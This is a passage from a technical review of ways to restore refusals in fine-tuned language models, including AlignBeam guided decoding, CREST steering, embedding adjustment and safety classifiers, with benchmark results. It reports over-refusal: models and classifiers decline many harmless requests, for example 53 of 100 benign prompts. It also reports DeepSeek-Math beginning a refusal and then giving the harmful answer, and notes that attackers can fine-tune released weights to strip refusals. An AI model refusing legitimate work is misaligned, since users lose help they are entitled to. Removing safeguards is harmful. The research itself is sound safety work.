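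Matching the two models' tokens by their text doesn't fully solve the problem. For example, after "I", the guide may have a single token for "cannot", while the target (the model that needs help refusing) uses two, "can" and "not".

| Next token | Guide | Target |
|---|---|---|
| "cannot" | 0.80 | no such token |
| "can" | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| "will" | 0.10 | 0.40 |

*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes a simple approach that pools the two vocabularies and gives each model's missing tokens a probability of zero. The average for "cannot" is then 0.40, which is too low because the target can also write the word as "can" followed by "not". The target's 0.60 for "can" covers both refusing and agreeing to help. If it follows "can" with "not" half of the time, it writes "I cannot" with a probability of 0.30, and the correct average is 0.55.

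Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, avoid this by working with next-byte probabilities, as Singh and colleagues did for distillation. They guided the base version of Llama 3.1 8B by adding the difference between the scores of two small OLMo 2 models, a chat version and its base version. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 0.9% to 33.5%. They did not test refusals, and generating one byte at a time is slower.

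### How AlignBeam translates

AlignBeam, which Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) introduced in June 2026, uses a rougher translation that keeps the target's own tokens. At each guided step, the program:

1. takes the guide's 50 most likely next tokens,
2. converts each to text and splits that text with the target's tokenizer,
3. if the result is a single token, adds α · p_guide + (1 − α) · p_target to that token's score,
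4. rescales the scores so that they sum to 1.

The mixing weight α sets how strongly the guide influences the choice. When the text splits into several tokens, the default version, Drop, skips it. Another version, First, counts it toward the first token. In the example above with α at 0.5, Drop skips "cannot" and gives "can" 0.35 and "will" 0.25, which rescale to 58% and 42%. First also counts "cannot" toward "can", which adds 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70 and raises "can" to 81% after rescaling.

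Neither result is a refusal yet, because "I can" could continue with "not" or "help". The next guided step might not supply "not", because "cannot" was one token in the guide's training data, so "can" was rarely followed by a separate "not". Hayase and colleagues report a similar example from OLMo 2, which assigns "world" a probability of 3% after "Hello" but assigns "ld" only about 0.05% after "Hello wor". This should be a minor problem in English, since most vocabularies have single tokens for common refusal words. In AlignBeam's tests on models from different families, about 12% of the guide's tokens split into several.

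The translation also limits the target to tokens that match one of the guide's top 50. If a developer used the original chat model to guide a version with added tokens, the new tokens could never appear in the guided steps, because no old token translates into them. The new tokens therefore couldn't displace an English refusal. But a refusal in Telugu would have to start with the smaller old tokens, which the adapted model has learned not to use. These effects follow from the method's design, but nobody has tested them.

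### Depth and mixing

AlignBeam normally starts three candidate replies with the three highest-scoring first tokens. It guides each reply for a set number of tokens, called the depth, and then the target model finishes the reply without guidance. A small judge model rates each reply for harm, and AlignBeam returns the safest. Chawla and colleagues used Qwen2.5 3B Instruct as both guide and judge.

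They varied the depth on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with α at 0.85. The table shows the percentage of requests refused. The requests in OR-Bench-Hard are harmless but look harmful.

| Test | No AlignBeam | Priming alone | 3 guided tokens | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 17.5 | 30.4 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 96.2 | 97.3 |
| HarmBench | 13.8 | 17.4 | 77.8 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
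| OR-Bench-Hard | 11.0 | 14.7 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 23.2 | 32.4 |
| XSTest | 5.6 | 9.6 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 42.7 |

Starting several candidates and choosing among them ("priming alone") helped a little, and guiding three tokens produced most of the remaining improvement. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that refusals depend on the first few tokens. The same three tokens also caused most of the extra refusals on the other two tests. The XSTest figures overstate over-refusal because Chawla and colleagues used the full set, which includes 200 unsafe requests (*Safe Transformer*, 2026).

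With six guided tokens, the model refused 41.2% of AdvBench prompts at an α of 0.1, 81.0% at 0.25 and 94.4% at 0.5, with no gain from raising α to 0.75. The default settings are therefore six tokens and an α of 0.5.

The guide's safety training also matters. When the guide was replaced with its base version, AdvBench refusals fell from 94.4% to 69.4%. Chawla and colleagues attribute the remaining refusals to the search among candidates, but priming alone reached only 30.4%. The base guide probably contributed some refusals itself, especially since it normally receives a short safety prompt.

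### Results for each model

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused without and with AlignBeam. HarmBench-Contextual contains requests in a specialist setting, Sorry-Bench covers 44 kinds of harm, and WildJailbreak contains requests hidden inside longer stories or instructions.

| Target | AdvBench | HarmBench | HarmBench-Contextual | Sorry-Bench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
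| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 17.5 → 94.4 | 15.0 → 79.6 | 8.1 → 79.0 | 10.9 → 61.4 | 13.3 → 19.7 |
| MedLlama 3 8B | 40.2 → 91.7 | 16.8 → 78.4 | 9.7 → 69.4 | 18.0 → 63.2 | 14.1 → 16.2 |
| Finance-Llama3 8B | 29.6 → 94.8 | 23.4 → 79.6 | 30.6 → 80.6 | 55.2 → 65.7 | 42.7 → 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B Instruct | 11.2 → 80.6 | 12.6 → 63.5 | 9.7 → 61.3 | 13.2 → 45.0 | 11.5 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3 8B (base) | 91.9 → 95.8 | 61.7 → 80.8 | 37.1 → 71.0 | 39.5 → 63.4 | 16.1 → 20.9 |

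Only Qwen3 shares the guide's vocabulary, so the first four rows show that the translation works across vocabularies, at least in English. The method also raised Llama 3.1 70B's AdvBench refusals from 16.4% to 87.3%. But several of these targets never had safety training, so the experiments mostly show that a guide can add refusals to a model that lacks them.

AlignBeam did little against WildJailbreak, where the harm may emerge only after the guided opening. DeepSeek-Math needed 20 guided tokens because with six it began a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, which still sometimes happened with 20.

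These figures come from searching replies for a list of refusal phrases, which includes "I cannot" but not "I can't", so they can miss refusals. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the guide, the search found refusals in only 7.1% of AdvBench replies, while a judge model rated 99.6% harmless. According to the judge, AlignBeam with its usual guide raised the base Llama model's share of harmless replies from 52.5% to 98.3%. Many of the harmless replies without AlignBeam were probably nonsense rather than refusals.

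The experiment closest to repairing a chat model used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after LoRA training on wealth-management conversations. AlignBeam raised the share of replies judged safe from 75.7% to 85.0% on Sorry-Bench and from 95.2% to 98.2% on HarmBench. But on WildJailbreak, that share fell from 81.4% to 62.9%. The model also declined 53 of 100 harmless requests in JBB-Benign. A weak guide can therefore reduce the safety and usefulness of a model that still has most of its refusals.

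With three candidates, replies took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long. For the base Llama model, the average time rose from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. Using one candidate and no judge roughly doubled the time and kept about 80% of the safety gain. In this faster mode, with a more permissive prompt for the guide, DeepSeek-Math's GSM8K score fell only from 77.0% to 76.6%. That doesn't show how much ability the model loses in the slower, safer setting.

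### Safety prompts and classifiers

Chawla and colleagues compared AlignBeam with simpler methods on the base Llama model. The table shows refusal percentages, and lower is better in the last two columns.

| Measure | AdvBench | HarmBench | OR-Bench-Hard | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Safety prompt | 15.6 | 10.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Fixed refusal opening | 97.7 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
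| Llama Guard on requests | 99.4 | 98.2 | 34.5 | 38.0 |
| Llama Guard on replies | 99.4 | 98.2 | 34.6 | 39.0 |
| AlignBeam | 94.4 | 79.6 | 22.3 | 26.0 |

Llama Guard blocked more harmful requests than AlignBeam but also more harmless ones. The fixed opening did about as well as AlignBeam and needed no guide.

The safety prompt failed, but this was a poor test because a base model has not learned to follow instructions. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety prompt raised one model's refusals of unsafe XSTest requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but also raised its refusals of safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. A safety prompt may work less well after a vocabulary change, because the models Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted became worse at following instructions.

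*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) independently tested classifiers on 1,100 harmful medical requests and 1,000 ordinary medical exam questions. A small version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 1,085 of the harmful requests and 74 of the exam questions. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 506 harmful requests and 2 exam questions. Llama Guard made far fewer mistakes on harmless requests here than in AlignBeam's comparison, probably because exam questions look less suspicious than the requests in OR-Bench-Hard.

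Blocking can also remove helpful replies. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already handled nearly all of the harmful medical requests safely, often with useful advice about getting help. Adding Llama Guard lowered its unsafe replies from 1.6% to 0.1%, but also lowered its score for safe, helpful replies from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100.

A classifier could substitute for realignment because it doesn't depend on the changed model's vocabulary, but only if it works in the language of the request. *To Lie or Not to Lie* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B on requests to write misinformation. The classifier flagged fewer than 10% of the requests in Igbo, compared with 30% to 50% or more in many other languages. Developers often add tokens for the languages that classifiers handle worst. AlignBeam's guide, which Chawla and colleagues tested only in English, could have the same problem.

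### Adjusting the model's internal vectors

Guiding a whole reply, rather than just its opening, can damage correct answers. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested a method that mixes in a guide model's probabilities wherever the target model is uncertain. With Qwen3 8B as the guide, a mathematics model's GSM8K score fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. The guide often kept the model writing after it had finished its answer, and most of the wrong replies contained the correct answer earlier in the text.

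Their alternative, CREST, resembles adding the refusal direction back, except that the direction comes from another model. From 100 prompts, it estimates a linear map W between the two models' activations, so their vocabularies don't need to match. The target then writes up to 15 tokens. If its activations look unsafe, CREST changes them for the next 50 tokens:

h ← h + α · ρ · W d

Here d is the guide's direction from the reply so far towards a safe one, ρ is the usual length of the target's activations, and α sets the strength. CREST took 1.3 times as long as normal generation, compared with 2.8 and 7.0 times for two methods that mix or replace tokens. The gains were small. The share of a programming model's replies with insecure code fell from 18% to 14%, and a mathematics model's XSTest score rose from 92% to 96%. A medical model that already refused 99% of unsafe requests showed no change.

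Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, adjust the vectors of the prompt's tokens instead. Their program makes small random changes to these vectors, generates replies, and has OpenAI's moderation service score them for harm. It then moves the vectors to lower the score. On 2,000 disguised harmful requests, the number of flagged replies from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 218 to zero. For Gemma 3 1B, whose safety training may be weaker, it fell only from 278 to 59. The same service guided the changes and judged the results, so these figures may be too favourable. The researchers say the method strengthens existing safety training but can't fully replace it.

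Every adjusted vector still had its original token as its nearest neighbour. Embedding changes too small to turn one token into another can therefore alter whether a model gives a harmful answer. This makes it more plausible that retrained embeddings could affect refusals, although reversing the method to increase harm did not work.

### What each measure needs

| Measure | Access to the changed model | Other model needed |
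|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | Its prompt | None |
| Separate classifier | Requests or replies only | The classifier |
| AlignBeam | Next-token probabilities | A guide, and usually a judge |
| CREST | Activations | A guide |
| Adjusted input vectors | Input embeddings | A moderation service |

A developer who can use a model only through another company's service can usually add a prompt and a classifier. The other three measures require more access, which anyone who runs the model's weights has.

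### Hosted and released models

These measures work only if whoever runs the model uses them. A company that hosts its adapted model can apply them to every request and update them when they fail. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the prompt, classifier or guide. People can do this by accident, because loading the weights into standard software doesn't add these protections.

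OpenAI's *gpt oss model card* describes this difference for its open models. After release, OpenAI can't add protections or withdraw access, and developers may need extra safeguards to match those built into its hosted services. The card also warns that attackers could fine-tune the released models to bypass refusals. Repairing the weights is therefore not a permanent protection either, but an attacker has to do some training to undo the repair, while leaving out a classifier takes no training.

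A developer who plans to release an adapted model could still use a guide before release, by collecting the refusals the model gives with the guide and training the model on them. This would put the refusals into the weights, so the model could run without the guide. Before training, the developer would have to remove replies that begin with a refusal but then give the harmful answer. Chawla and colleagues did not try this approach.
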